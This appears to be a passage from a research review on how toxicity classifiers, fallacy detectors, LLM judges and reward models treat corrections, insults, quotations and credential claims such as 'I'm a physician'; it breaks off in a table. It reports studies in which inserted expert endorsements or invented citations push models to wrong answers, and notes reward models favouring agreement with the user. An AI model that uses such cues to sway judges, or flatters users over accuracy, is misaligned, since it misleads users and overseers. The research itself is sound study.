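Plain hostility is the more likely explanation. The team told the language model in its prompt that counterspeech may be hostile or contain insults, and the published examples include "ok incel" and a reply that begins by calling the newcomer a dipshit. Other examples are milder, such as "Says who" and "That's a bit of a generalization, don't you think?" Labeling errors may also have raised the average. When people checked 100 replies that the model had labeled counterspeech at the confidence level used in the main analysis,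 about 81 were counterspeech, and some of the rest may have been hate speech.

Most of this counterspeech is unlike expert correction, such as a doctor explaining what antibiotics do. Somebody who answers a racist generalisation may be disputing a fact, defending a person or expressing disgust. The study does show that people on the right side of an argument can be nasty about it, and when they are, a toxicity classifier is correct to give them high scores.

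### Three reasons for a high score

A correction can score high for toxicity because it insults someone, because it repeats offensive words from the claim it opposes, or merely because it is firm.

"Antibiotics don't cure flu, you idiot" is insulting, so a high score would be correct by Perspective's definition. "It's false that women are too stupid to vote" repeats an insult in order to reject it, so a high score would be a false positive. "Antibiotics don't cure flu" is firm but not insulting. A high score would mean the classifier penalises flat contradiction, which would affect anyone who corrects people plainly, including experts.

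The remedies differ too. Corrections that repeat offensive words need a classifier that can recognise quotation and denial. If classifiers penalise firmness, developers would have to change the training labels. When a correction is insulting, either the author has to leave out the insult or a moderator has to decide that the information is valuable enough to keep the correction anyway.

The scores of real corrections on Twitter and Reddit mix these cases. To separate them, researchers must either read and sort the corrections before scoring them or change the wording themselves.

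### Using a claim and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "Antibiotics cure flu" uses the sentence to make a claim, while someone who writes "The claim that antibiotics cure flu is wrong" mentions the claim and denies it. Quotation marks are the formal way to signal a mention, but people often leave them out online.

Corrections often mention a claim's words in order to reject it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared 1,826 harmful statements with replies that opposed them. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. A classifier that reacts to those words without distinguishing mentioning them from using them will confuse the reply with the claim.

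To measure how often this happens, the team gave several classifiers both the harmful statements and the replies. The false claims and their corrections came from He and colleagues' work on vaccines. Some of the corrections were real tweets, and college students wrote others on request. For hate speech, the team used replies written by people it calls human experts. The table gives the share of replies that each classifier wrongly labelled as hate speech or misinformation, and the share of harmful statements that it missed.

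| Task | Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Perspective, "insult" score | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| Hate speech | Perspective, "toxicity" score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Hate speech | Perspective, "identity attack" score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Hate speech | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Hate speech | GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | RoBERTa fake-news model | 97.9% | 5.1% |
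| Misinformation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Misinformation | GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |

Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of replies to hate speech. The test seems to have used only 90 replies, because all the hate-speech percentages are multiples of 1/90, and the margin of error on the 20% is about 7.5 points either way. The RoBERTa model flagged nearly everything, including nearly every correction of misinformation, so it was useless in general rather than biased against corrections.

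Perspective's three scores rate the same replies, but the insult score flagged only 4.4% of them. It is less sensitive overall, but it caught 39% of the hateful statements, so it does respond to real insults. Most of the replies that Perspective called toxic probably contained no insults and were flagged because they mentioned Jews, Muslims or gay people while defending them.

The results for GPT-4 fit this explanation. It wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies that defended Jews and 0.8% of those that defended migrants. The words that help a model recognise an attack on a group also seem to make it flag a defence of that group.

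Gligorić and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the corrections of misinformation. It labeled 16% of the corrections it had misjudged in this way as misinformation, compared with 4% of those it had judged correctly. For replies to hate speech, the difference was smaller, 12.5% against 6.9%, and could easily be due to chance. These differences don't prove that confusing use with mention causes the wrong label, because a badly written correction might cause both mistakes.

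#### Quotation marks

Quotation marks seemed to make errors more likely, even though their purpose is to separate the writer's words from someone else's. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of misinformation corrections that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of those that didn't. For replies to hate speech, the figures were 29% and 7%.

Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people use quotation marks when they repeat the worst language word for word. If so, the quoted language causes the misclassifications, not the quotation marks. The percentages also imply that only about 20 corrections of misinformation and seven replies to hate speech contained quotation marks, so GPT-4's 29% is probably two replies out of seven. These results are a poor basis for telling people to stop quoting.

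#### Strong denials

Gligorić and colleagues compared the vocabulary of corrections that GPT-4 labelled as misinformation with that of corrections it handled properly. (A formula in the paper reverses the two groups, but the explanation and conclusions are clear.) More surprisingly, strong wording was more common in the corrections GPT-4 handled properly, which contained more words like "fake", "lying", "lies" and "misleading". The wrongly flagged corrections contained more words like "vaccine", "gene", "mRNA" and "please".

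A blunt denial thus seems to have been less likely than a courteous one to be mistaken for misinformation. This makes sense because "That's a lie" makes the writer's position clear, whereas a calm explanation of what mRNA does can resemble the false claim it answers. But a toxicity classifier could well give "That's a lie" the higher score, so the tone that helps a writer avoid being flagged by one classifier may increase the risk of being flagged by the other.

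However, vaccine vocabulary, rather than courteous wording, may have caused GPT-4's errors. He and colleagues had told their students to write politely and give evidence, and a typical student reply explains how mRNA vaccines work and ends with "Please do not say the misinformation again." The real tweets were shorter and angrier and often contained no biology. Courtesy and vaccine vocabulary therefore tend to occur in the same replies, so comparing word counts can't show which of them caused the errors.

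#### Teaching the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues reduced these mistakes by adding three things to GPT-4's instructions: an explanation that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful, a few worked examples, and a request to reason step by step. The share of replies wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation.

GPT-4 became only slightly worse at catching harmful statements. The share it caught fell from 80.0% to 77.6% for hate speech and from 92.0% to 89.6% for misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's false positives on misinformation fell by 73%, but it also caught 27% fewer false claims, which suggests that the weaker model had simply become less likely to flag anything.

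Both models are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The remedy should still work with any classifier that follows written instructions, but it can't help a site that relies on Perspective, which doesn't accept them.

Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their own remedy: people can harass those they disagree with by phrasing the harassment as counterspeech. A classifier that is more lenient toward anything resembling a correction would also be more lenient toward this harassment. The researchers also assumed that the replies in their experiment should not be flagged. Nobody checked each correction for accuracy, and a confident correction can be wrong.

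### Words that raise scores by themselves

The use and mention experiment suggests that particular words matter, and two other tests examine their effect more directly. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, with five million queries. One experiment replaced the name of one social group with that of another and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The audit found that the services often rely on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech, and that they flag too much counterspeech.

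A service's error rate depends a great deal on the texts. In the same audit, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless texts in one dataset and 42.3% in another. The 20% that Gligorić and colleagues measured therefore can't be applied to corrections in general.

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested words beyond the usual lists of group names. They took 2,671 words from transcripts of three American television programmes and put each into five short sentences, such as "We wrote WORD on the page" and "Did he say WORD?" All five sentences mention the word without using it, so none should count as uncivil. Two versions of a sentence that differ only in that word form a matched pair.

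Some ordinary words pushed at least one of the five sentences to 0.5 or above, including "Muslim", "gay", "women", "die", "shooting", "brain", "hypocrisy" and "kill". A pharmacist could hardly explain antibiotics without saying that they kill bacteria, though a whole sentence about killing bacteria might still score below 0.5 because the surrounding words matter. Only about half of the offensive words reached 0.5 in any of the five sentences, so Perspective was not just matching words.

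Another 325 inoffensive words never reached 0.5 but scored above the usual range. Many are hard to avoid in a correction, including "lie", "lies", "fake" and "fraud", medical terms such as "drug", "illness", "epidemic" and "HIV", and the words "you" and "your". In Yue's experiments years later, "you" and "your" also made Claude Haiku more likely to call a comment toxic.

The effect of one such word may be tiny. Typical words averaged 0.09 across the five sentences, and Hede and colleagues listed a word if its average exceeded that by two standard deviations (about 0.02). They thought several of these words together could push a sentence over a threshold but didn't test this. One word at the bottom of the list would explain almost none of the gap between 0.116 and 0.411 that Miyazaki and colleagues found on Twitter.

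For comparison with Perspective's scores, two people rated each of 219 excerpts from the transcripts on a scale from 1 (most civil) to 10 (most uncivil). PBS NewsHour averaged 3.9, The Rachel Maddow Show on MSNBC 5.0 and Hannity on Fox News 7.1. Perspective also gave Hannity the highest average, 0.33, but it scored PBS (0.17) slightly above MSNBC (0.15).

PBS scored too high partly because its excerpts contained many words that raise scores, and partly because guests used or repeated strong language while describing something serious. For example, a teacher from a school where there had been a shooting called a proposal to arm teachers the "stupidest" thing she had ever heard. MSNBC scored too low because its incivility was mostly sarcasm, which Perspective did not detect.

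One of the sarcastic excerpts is a condescending correction. A speaker on MSNBC says the president doesn't read, suggests that somebody read him the relevant part of the Constitution, and correctly explains that Congress, not the president, has the power to appropriate money. The human raters gave the excerpt 7.75 out of 10 for incivility, but Perspective gave it only 0.15, less than the average for PBS.

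This is a single example, but it is consistent with the weak correlation between condescension and toxicity scores in the Unhealthy Comments Corpus. Perspective may give a correction full of elaborate sarcasm a lower toxicity score than a calm discussion of killings and rape. Hede and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective, and the neural network that replaced it in 2022 may score particular words differently.

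### Firmness and expertise

The evidence about repeated and topical words is the strongest, because researchers changed or isolated the words. Hede and colleagues tested sentences and found that single words can raise a score even when nobody is being uncivil. Hickey and colleagues edited text and found that slurs and formatted quotations contributed little to the high scores on Reddit. Both findings can be true because a word can have a strong effect and still be too rare to shift an average.

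The evidence on insults is less direct. Human labels would be the best way to identify them, but the study with rudeness labels has no classifier scores, and the large studies with scores don't separate insulting corrections from civil ones. For the roughly 90 replies to hate speech, Perspective's separate insult score suggests that insults were rare.

None of these studies isolated the effect of firmness, which would require scoring matched pairs such as "Antibiotics don't cure flu" and "I don't think antibiotics cure flu". The nearest evidence is that GPT-4 was less likely to call a correction misinformation when it contained strong denials. That finding concerns misinformation labels rather than toxicity scores and, if anything, favours firmness. The claim that toxicity classifiers penalise firm corrections is therefore still a conjecture as far as these studies go.

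No study here varies expertise, tone and truth independently. Gligorić and colleagues used replies that people they call experts wrote in response to hate speech, but had no similar replies by non-experts for comparison. The texts in their examples don't mention any qualifications.

Miyazaki and colleagues sorted Twitter users by the words in their profiles and calculated the share of each group's responses to false tweets that debunked them. The share was highest, at 27%, among users with conservative profiles. It was lowest, at 17%, in a group whose profiles featured words such as "health", "news" and "business", the only group with "science" among its twenty most common words. Mentioning science in a profile doesn't make someone an expert, but if people with scientific interests seldom join these arguments, the scores of real corrections on Twitter mostly reflect how partisans talk to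 each other.

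## Appeals to credentials: flagged as fallacies, trusted by AI judges

Two lines of research help show how automated systems treat a writer who says "I'm a physician", which the studies of real corrections on Twitter and Reddit reveal little about. In the first, researchers build fallacy detectors, which are classifiers that label faulty arguments, usually with "appeal to authority" as one of the labels. These detectors often flag sound appeals to real experts. In the second, researchers test whether an expert's endorsement changes which answer a language model picks as a judge. The models often make the opposite error and follow an expert who endorses a wrong answer.

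### When a credential is a good reason to believe something

Works on logic list the argument from authority as legitimate about as often as they list it as a fallacy, and both views have some merit. Physicians make mistakes, so a physician's word doesn't prove a claim about antibiotics. But a physician is far more likely than a random stranger to be right about them, and hardly anyone has time to check the biology themselves.

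The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, identified what makes such an appeal reasonable or unreasonable. Walton describes it as a pattern of argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. E is an expert in field D.
2. E asserts that claim A is true.
3. A belongs to field D.
4. Therefore, A is plausibly true.

The conclusion is provisional. Anyone who doubts it can ask one of six questions, and the argument no longer supports the conclusion until someone answers. The table applies these questions to the physician's reply from the earlier example: "I'm a physician. Antibiotics don't cure flu. A virus causes flu, and antibiotics only work on bacteria."

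| Walton's question | Answer for the physician's reply |
|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert? | Unknown, because the text contains only the writer's word |
| Field: is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | Yes, if the writer is a physician |
| Opinion: what did E say that implies A? | E states A directly |
| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | Unknown |
| Consistency: does A agree with what other experts say? | Yes |
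| Backup evidence: does E have evidence for A? | Yes, the reply explains why the drug can't work |

A program would need some medical knowledge to judge consistency. Relevance is much easier to judge because the occupation and the topic are both in the text. "I'm an airline pilot. Antibiotics don't cure flu" is a bad appeal to expertise even though the claim is true, and a program could recognise this without verifying that the speaker is a pilot. None of the six questions concerns manners, so a physician can pass them while being condescending.

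The questions are precise enough to use in software. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) shows how to apply them in three computational models of argument, and *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) lists them as templates with blanks for the expert and the field. Most fallacy detectors learn from labelled examples instead of working through questions, so what they flag depends on what the annotators understood by "appeal to authority".

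### Three rules for labelling an appeal to authority

For *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, a competition for programs that find propaganda techniques in news articles, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) had six professional annotators mark 18 techniques in 536 articles. They then merged or dropped the rarest, which left 14. They defined an appeal to authority as calling a claim true "simply because a valid authority or expert on the issue supports it", with no other evidence. They also included appeals to people who aren't experts, so the category doesn't distinguish them from real experts who give no evidence.

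The way the annotators worked helps explain this. The organisers chose only techniques that people could judge from the article alone, so annotators could not check anyone's qualifications. One published example quotes a former Vatican diplomat in Washington confirming that another man has told the truth, which the diplomat may well have known. Walton treats statements from people in a position to know as a separate kind of argument, which requires no expertise.

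*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 200 annotated texts with more than 20 types of fallacy, uses a rule closer to Walton's view. It applies the label only to arguments that rely on somebody who "may not have relevant expertise" or whose expertise is questionable, and it exempts scientific consensus. The annotators could use Google and Wikipedia, so they had some chance of finding out who was an expert.

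Other parts of MAFALDA would classify even sound appeals to experts as fallacies. The formal version of the definition covers any case in which someone seen as an authority on the relevant facts makes a claim and the writer concludes that the claim is true. A good appeal to a physician fits that description. MAFALDA also defines a fallacy in general as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Every appeal to expert opinion is a fallacy by that definition, because even the best expert might be wrong.

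In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) search 50 news articles for "cognitive bias triggers", focusing on how a passage may affect its reader. One of these triggers is authority bias, which applies when a credential replaces evidence instead of accompanying it. Their guide for annotators gives the example of an invented nutrition expert. The passage counts as authority bias if she merely warns that a new infant formula could be devastating, but not if she reports the results of her own study of 4,200 cases.

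The three rules agree about the physician's reply, but only because of its last sentence.

| Reply | SemEval-2020 | MAFALDA | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a physician. Antibiotics don't cure flu. A virus causes flu, and antibiotics only work on bacteria." | No | No | No |
| "I'm a physician. Antibiotics don't cure flu." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I'm an airline pilot. Antibiotics don't cure flu." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

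Some of these answers are disputable. A strict annotator might say the full reply offers no evidence, since it explains the biology without citing a source. Under MAFALDA's rule, an annotator could also call an anonymous physician's expertise "questionable". The consensus exemption wouldn't apply because the reply doesn't mention a consensus, although it would cover "Doctors agree that antibiotics don't cure flu."

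All three replies are accurate, so the labels don't measure truth. The labels give experts an incentive to explain themselves, which is probably good for readers, but a physician with time for only one line would get the fallacy label under two of the three rules.

Annotators apply such rules unevenly. Fettach and De Bie compared their labels with those from a later SemEval competition that covered the same articles. Among the 32 articles with at least one label from that competition, BAIT's annotators found authority bias in 12, only three of which also had the competition's label for appeal to authority. Fettach and De Bie attribute the difference to their stricter requirement that the credential replace evidence. That requirement could explain why BAIT's annotators passed over articles that the competition labeled, but not why they labeled nine that the competition didn't. More likely,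 the two sets of annotators noticed different passages.

Training examples can also blur distinctions that the rules make. *AMELIA* (2025), which presents language models trained for tasks involving arguments, reprints a passage that says all the experts agree about climate change and then quotes Barack Obama. The passage is labeled "appeal to authority" on the grounds that the authority figure may not have relevant expertise. That objection is fair for Obama, but the label covers the whole passage. A model trained on enough such examples could learn to treat "all the experts agree" as a sign of a fallacy.

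### Testing fallacy detectors on valid arguments

Fallacy detectors look fairly accurate on the usual tests. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, argue that this is because the tests leave out the hard cases.

A typical test set contains comments with various fallacies, plus comments labelled "none". A detector's false-positive rate is the share of "none" comments it flags. Two annotators examined 183 "none" comments from four datasets and found only three that made proper use of a kind of reasoning that one of the fallacies misuses (citing a relevant expert, for example). The rest were other kinds of argument, fragments, or remarks that made no argument. Flagging every appeal to an expert would therefore barely raise a detector's false-positive rate.

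Singh and colleagues created the missing cases. They started with fallacious comments from CoCoLoFa, a dataset of comments on news articles. For each one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two valid arguments on the same topic, in a similar style and of similar length. If the original comment cited a talk-show host on climate change, the two new arguments might be as follows:

- The matched argument uses the same kind of reasoning correctly, for example by citing a climate scientist.
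- The wrong-scheme argument uses another kind of reasoning, for example by describing a realistic chain of consequences. This is the sound counterpart of a different fallacy, the slippery slope.

A second language model, DeepSeek, removed arguments that didn't fit their instructions, leaving 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments. The main detector was ModernBERT, a small language model the team had trained to sort CoCoLoFa comments into eight fallacies and "none".

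The wrong-scheme arguments control for the possibility that a detector flags machine-written comments only because they have unusual features. Such features would affect both sets of arguments, so they wouldn't lead the detector to label the climate scientist argument an appeal to authority and the chain-of-consequences argument something else.

#### What the detector flagged

ModernBERT flagged 58.9% of the matched arguments as fallacies, compared with 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own "none" comments. It gave the original fallacy's label to about 41% of matched arguments and 0.4% of wrong-scheme arguments, a difference of 40.9 percentage points. It labelled 85.9% of wrong-scheme arguments with the fallacy that corresponds to the reasoning they did use. The detector had learned to recognise kinds of reasoning, and it flagged them even when the writer had used them well.

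Three people checked a sample of the matched arguments without seeing the detector's output, and confirmed 67 of 72 as valid. Of the 53 confirmed arguments based on CoCoLoFa, ModernBERT flagged 30, or 56.6%. Subtle mistakes by the generator therefore don't explain the result.

The control is less clean than Singh and colleagues suggest. For the wrong-scheme arguments, they instructed Gemini to make sure a reader would identify the intended type, which they referred to by the fallacy's name. They included no such check for the matched arguments. This may have made the wrong-scheme arguments unusually blatant, which could help explain why ModernBERT flagged 93.5% of them. People also confirmed only 77.5% of a sample of the wrong-scheme arguments as valid. The 40.9-point gap is less vulnerable to this problem, because a bad argument about consequences still isn't an appeal to authority.

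#### Results for appeals to authority

On CoCoLoFa, Singh and colleagues report a gap of between 31.8 and 73.1 points for six of the eight fallacies, and a smaller one for appeals to nature and false dilemmas. Appeal to authority is one of the six, so its gap was at least 31.8 points, but they don't give a separate figure for it.

Another dataset, Argotario, has a label for "irrelevant authority". The same detector flagged 78.8% of the valid counterparts to irrelevant authority, compared with 6.8% of the valid counterparts to hasty generalisations and 11.7% of Argotario's ordinary "none" comments. Citing an expert therefore seems to be an especially strong cue for the detector.

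The 78.8% figure needs some caution because nobody checked the Argotario arguments by hand. In the sample from the other datasets, the checkers confirmed only 77.8% of the authority arguments as valid, apparently seven of nine. If the same share of Argotario's were valid and the detector correctly flagged all the invalid ones, it would still have flagged about 73% of the valid ones.

#### Arguments that people wrote

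The team also looked for valid arguments of the right kind that people had written before the study, and found 13. ModernBERT flagged seven of them, compared with 19% of genuine arguments that used other kinds of reasoning, though 13 comments are too few for a reliable rate. It labeled one comment citing the scientific consensus on climate change as an appeal to the majority, which is close to the mistake that MAFALDA's exemption for consensus should prevent.

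A larger test used 473 arguments from the Touché 2026 competition, whose organisers had chosen valid arguments that resemble fallacies. ModernBERT flagged 26.2% of these, compared with 16.3% of ordinary Reddit comments and 42.9% of the matched arguments based on Reddit. The effect therefore extends beyond the team's own material, but is weaker there. Singh and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates of a detector's behaviour in deployment, because the rates also depend on the generator.

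### Language models as fallacy detectors

ModernBERT might have learned this tendency from CoCoLoFa's labels, so Singh and colleagues gave the same comments to three general-purpose language models without training them on the dataset. Earlier tests of such models provide little evidence about how they treat sound appeals to experts. For instance, in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) mostly used texts that annotators had already labelled fallacious and asked the models to name the fallacy.

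The new test used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. They had to choose from the eight fallacies and "none" without writing out any reasoning. The last column of the table comes from a second run, in which they were only asked whether the comment contained a logical fallacy, yes or no.

| Detector | "None" comments flagged | Matched arguments flagged | Gap in use of the original fallacy's label | Matched minus "none", yes-or-no prompt |
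|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 points | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 points | −7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 points | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 points | −25.6 points |

When the prompt listed the fallacies, all three models also tended to label a valid argument as the fallacy it resembled. Sonnet 5, the most capable, did this less than Haiku 4.5, but still often. Under the yes-or-no prompt, all three flagged the matched arguments less often than ordinary "none" comments.

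Singh and colleagues attribute the reversal to the list, which makes a model commit to a type. An ordinary comment often fits none of the eight types, so the model answers "none", but a comment that cites a scientist resembles "appeal to authority" closely enough to get that label. The yes-or-no prompt has no such label. Many "none" comments are also careless, and a model might reasonably call some of them illogical.

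The models may still have wrongly flagged many of the valid arguments, even though they flagged more of the others. But the reversal suggests that a simple precaution for anyone using a language model to screen arguments is to have the model decide whether an argument is faulty before showing it a list of fallacy names. Letting the model reason first might also help, though the team didn't test that.

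#### The same mistake in news articles

For BAIT, which uses longer texts, Fettach and De Bie asked six leading models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, to mark the passages in the 50 news articles that would trigger each bias. After seeing ten annotated articles as examples, the models found authority bias in 30 articles on average, compared with 19 in the final human labels.

Of the passages that the models marked for authority bias, 53% were in articles where the human labels included no authority bias. The models seemed to be reacting to words such as "expert", "study" and "according to". These words appeared in 59% of the passages that the models marked for authority bias but no annotator had marked for anything, compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. In one article without any triggers, all six models marked a sentence that cited a public health agency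 as the source of a fact.

The models had less guidance than the annotators, because their prompt gave a one-line definition of each bias instead of the full guide. A person who read only that line might also mark too many experts. But ordinary users of a language model are likely to write short definitions too, so the same errors could occur in casual use. For example, a forum that told a model to flag "manipulative appeals to authority", with no further explanation, could flag posts that cite health agencies.

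### How expertise changes a model's answers

When a language model has to choose an answer, a credential tends to have the opposite effect. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added a line saying, without reasons, that a person of a certain rank endorsed a particular answer. The medical ranks ran from first-year student to board-certified physician. Each rank endorsed right answers in one set of prompts and wrong answers in another.

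The clearest results came from a small version of the model DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, it answered 54.3% of them correctly.

| Person endorsing an answer | Accuracy when the endorsed answer is right | Accuracy when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
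| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

A physician's wrong endorsement cut the model's accuracy by about two thirds. It also made the model more confident, meaning its probabilities were more concentrated on a single answer. When a first-year student, the least expert endorser, backed the right answer, the model did worse than with no endorsement at all. Mammen and colleagues describe this effect as near zero, but their table shows a drop of 12.7 points. The model seems to have sometimes avoided an answer because a beginner endorsed it.

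#### Is it a mistake to trust the physician?

Mammen and colleagues call this deference a vulnerability, which it would be if somebody tried to mislead the model. In ordinary use, it could be sensible. The model answers 92.4% of questions correctly when the physician is right and 18.7% when the physician is wrong, so its accuracy would exceed the original 54.3% as long as physicians were right more than about 48% of the time. A real physician should do much better than that on a medical exam.

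The model can't check the credential. Anyone can type "a board-certified physician thinks the answer is B", and the model's accuracy then depends on whether the person typing is honest.

The results also vary between models. Qwen-2.5-14B answered 29.5% of the mathematics questions correctly without help and about 41% when a professor endorsed a wrong answer. Endorsing a wrong answer shouldn't improve a model's mathematics, so the endorsement must have affected the model in some other way. Several baseline scores were also close to chance, perhaps because the team read each answer directly from the model's probabilities instead of letting it write out its reasoning. Because the models didn't write out their reasoning, the experiment is weak evidence for the paper's claim that reasoning doesn't protect models against authority. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and the leading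 commercial models might behave differently.

#### Expert style and expert titles

Mammen and colleagues also wrote correct answers in the style of an expert and in the style of a beginner, without mentioning anyone's rank, and measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two. When they subtracted this difference from that activity while the model was answering, wrong endorsements by physicians did less damage.

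This suggests that a model represents an expert's title and an expert's way of writing in related ways. If so, a correction that merely sounds professional might get some of the same trust as one that begins with "I'm a physician". But the expert answers also used exact terminology, while the beginner's answers were chatty and vague, so the subtraction may have removed these differences along with authority. The published examples also inspire limited confidence, since the one headed "Medicine" is about neural networks.

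### When the model is the judge

Some developers use language models to judge answers. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They added statements claiming that an authority supported the wrong answer, and measured how often the models still chose the right one.

On factual questions with ten options each, average accuracy fell in all four subjects.

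| Subject | Without the authority statement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61% | 47% |
| Chemistry | 55% | 39% |
| History | 68% | 51% |
| Psychology | 77% | 66% |

Results varied widely around the averages. DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 94% to 91% in mathematics, whereas DeepSeek-V3 fell from 51% to 20% in chemistry. Models seem to rely less on an authority when they can work out the answer themselves, though DeepSeek-R1 still fell 17 points in history. In one chemistry example, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer, then abandoned it because of the authority's statement.

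Wang and colleagues also used four datasets of paired answers in which people had preferred one answer of each pair. Average accuracy barely changed in three of them. In the fourth it rose from 66% to 74%, even though the authority supported the answer that people had rejected. They suggest that mentioning an expert may prompt a model to check more thoroughly.

Chance is a simpler explanation. In the same paper's experiment on majority opinion, the same five models averaged 73% on that dataset before the team added anything. The starting figure therefore differed by seven points between the two experiments, so a gain of eight points is weak evidence of a real effect. The starting figures for the factual questions moved by no more than five points, much less than the 11 to 17 points that the models lost, so the harm on factual questions is better supported.

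Some newer tests make it hard to isolate the effect of authority. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds invented academic citations to wrong answers and also rewrites the right answers to sound casual or hesitant. If a judge then chooses the wrong answer, the cause may be the citation or the right answer's changed tone.

#### Citations and documents

In a larger experiment, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*) tested seven models on more than 220,000 prompts that combined true and false claims with real and invented citations. Any citation, real or invented, made the models more likely to hallucinate (produce false or made-up content). The effect was largest when an invented citation accompanied a true claim, which raised the hallucination rate by 3 to 22 percentage points.

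The prestige of the journal or other venue made almost no difference. Rank, by contrast, had a steep effect in *Who Endorsed It?*, although the two experiments measured different outcomes. A model may respond to the presence of a citation but not to its source, and still distinguish a student from a physician.

Authority doesn't act as a fixed bonus either. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Lee (2026) had six models mediate a dispute between a professor and a student, each of whom said the other had struck first. One had a facial bruise and a medical report, while the other claimed a broken foot but had no documentation. When the student had the report, the models protected the student. When the professor had it, that protection disappeared or reversed. The report was always paired with the bruise, so the study can't show which of them mattered. The models were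 also deciding whom to protect, not whose medical claim was true.

### An early rule against sounding like a doctor

At least one developer had considered credential claims several years earlier. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered questions and could search the web. They wrote some of the rules with help from a lawyer. One began "Do not give an impression of medical authority or expertise". The same rule allowed general discussion of biology and medicine but barred medical advice; Sparrow was to suggest a doctor instead.

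The rule affected training through a reward model. People received one rule at a time, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then reported whether it had. A model learned to predict these judgements, and the developers added its scores to the reward:

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

An answer that broke the medical rule would tend to receive a lower reward, even if its medical facts were right. "I'm a physician" would also have broken Sparrow's rule against pretending to have a human identity. The plain correction about viruses and bacteria was probably acceptable as general biology.

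The rule is sensible for a chatbot, because any claim it made to be a physician would be false. It would be a poor rule for moderating people, some of whom are physicians. The word "impression" also makes the rule broad, since a confident explanation might create an impression of expertise without mentioning any credential. The preference score, however, could have rewarded such an answer if people liked it. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, but this figure covers many rules and doesn't measure how well the medical rule worked.

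### Does it matter whether the credential is relevant?

As far as anyone has measured, the fallacy detectors respond more to the presence of an authority than to its relevance. In Argotario, a valid expert citation raised the flag rate by 67 points, from 11.7% to 78.8%. Even if the detector flagged every irrelevant authority, replacing the relevant expert with an irrelevant one could add only 21 points. A detector that worked as Walton recommends would flag arguments only slightly more often when they cite a relevant expert, and much more often when the expert is irrelevant.

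The experiments on answers and judgements don't settle whether models follow status or relevant expertise. Mammen and colleagues varied the endorsers' rank, but always used medical endorsers for medical questions and legal endorsers for legal ones. Their models distinguished a student from a physician, so they weren't reacting only to the mention of a person. But the study didn't test, for example, a senior lawyer endorsing a diagnosis. If a lawyer had as much influence on medical questions as a physician, the models would be following status, whereas if the lawyer had little influence, they would be using the credential roughly as a sensible reader does.

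None of these researchers ran a toxicity classifier on credential claims. The fallacy results don't show how one would score them, because fallacy annotators judge reasoning rather than rudeness. "I'm a physician" contains no insult and doesn't use the word "you", so it may barely change a toxicity score. It could also raise the score if annotators found such openings condescending. An easy test would be to take a few hundred plain corrections, add "I'm a physician" to one copy of each and "I'm an airline pilot" to another, and compare the scores.

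## How reward models score confidence, hedging and contradiction of the user

Reward models tend to score a confident statement above a hedged one, even when the confident one is wrong. This suggests that AI training mostly doesn't punish people and systems for sounding sure of themselves. Reward models also tend to score answers higher when they agree with the user, which puts corrections at a disadvantage however an AI assistant words them.

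### Plain, emphatic and hedged answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested how confident wording affects reward model scores. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score responses to questions about capital cities. The responses used 30 phrases that language models often produce, which the team sorted into plain, emphatic and hedged wording.

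| Wording | Example | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's Nouakchott." | 4.03 |
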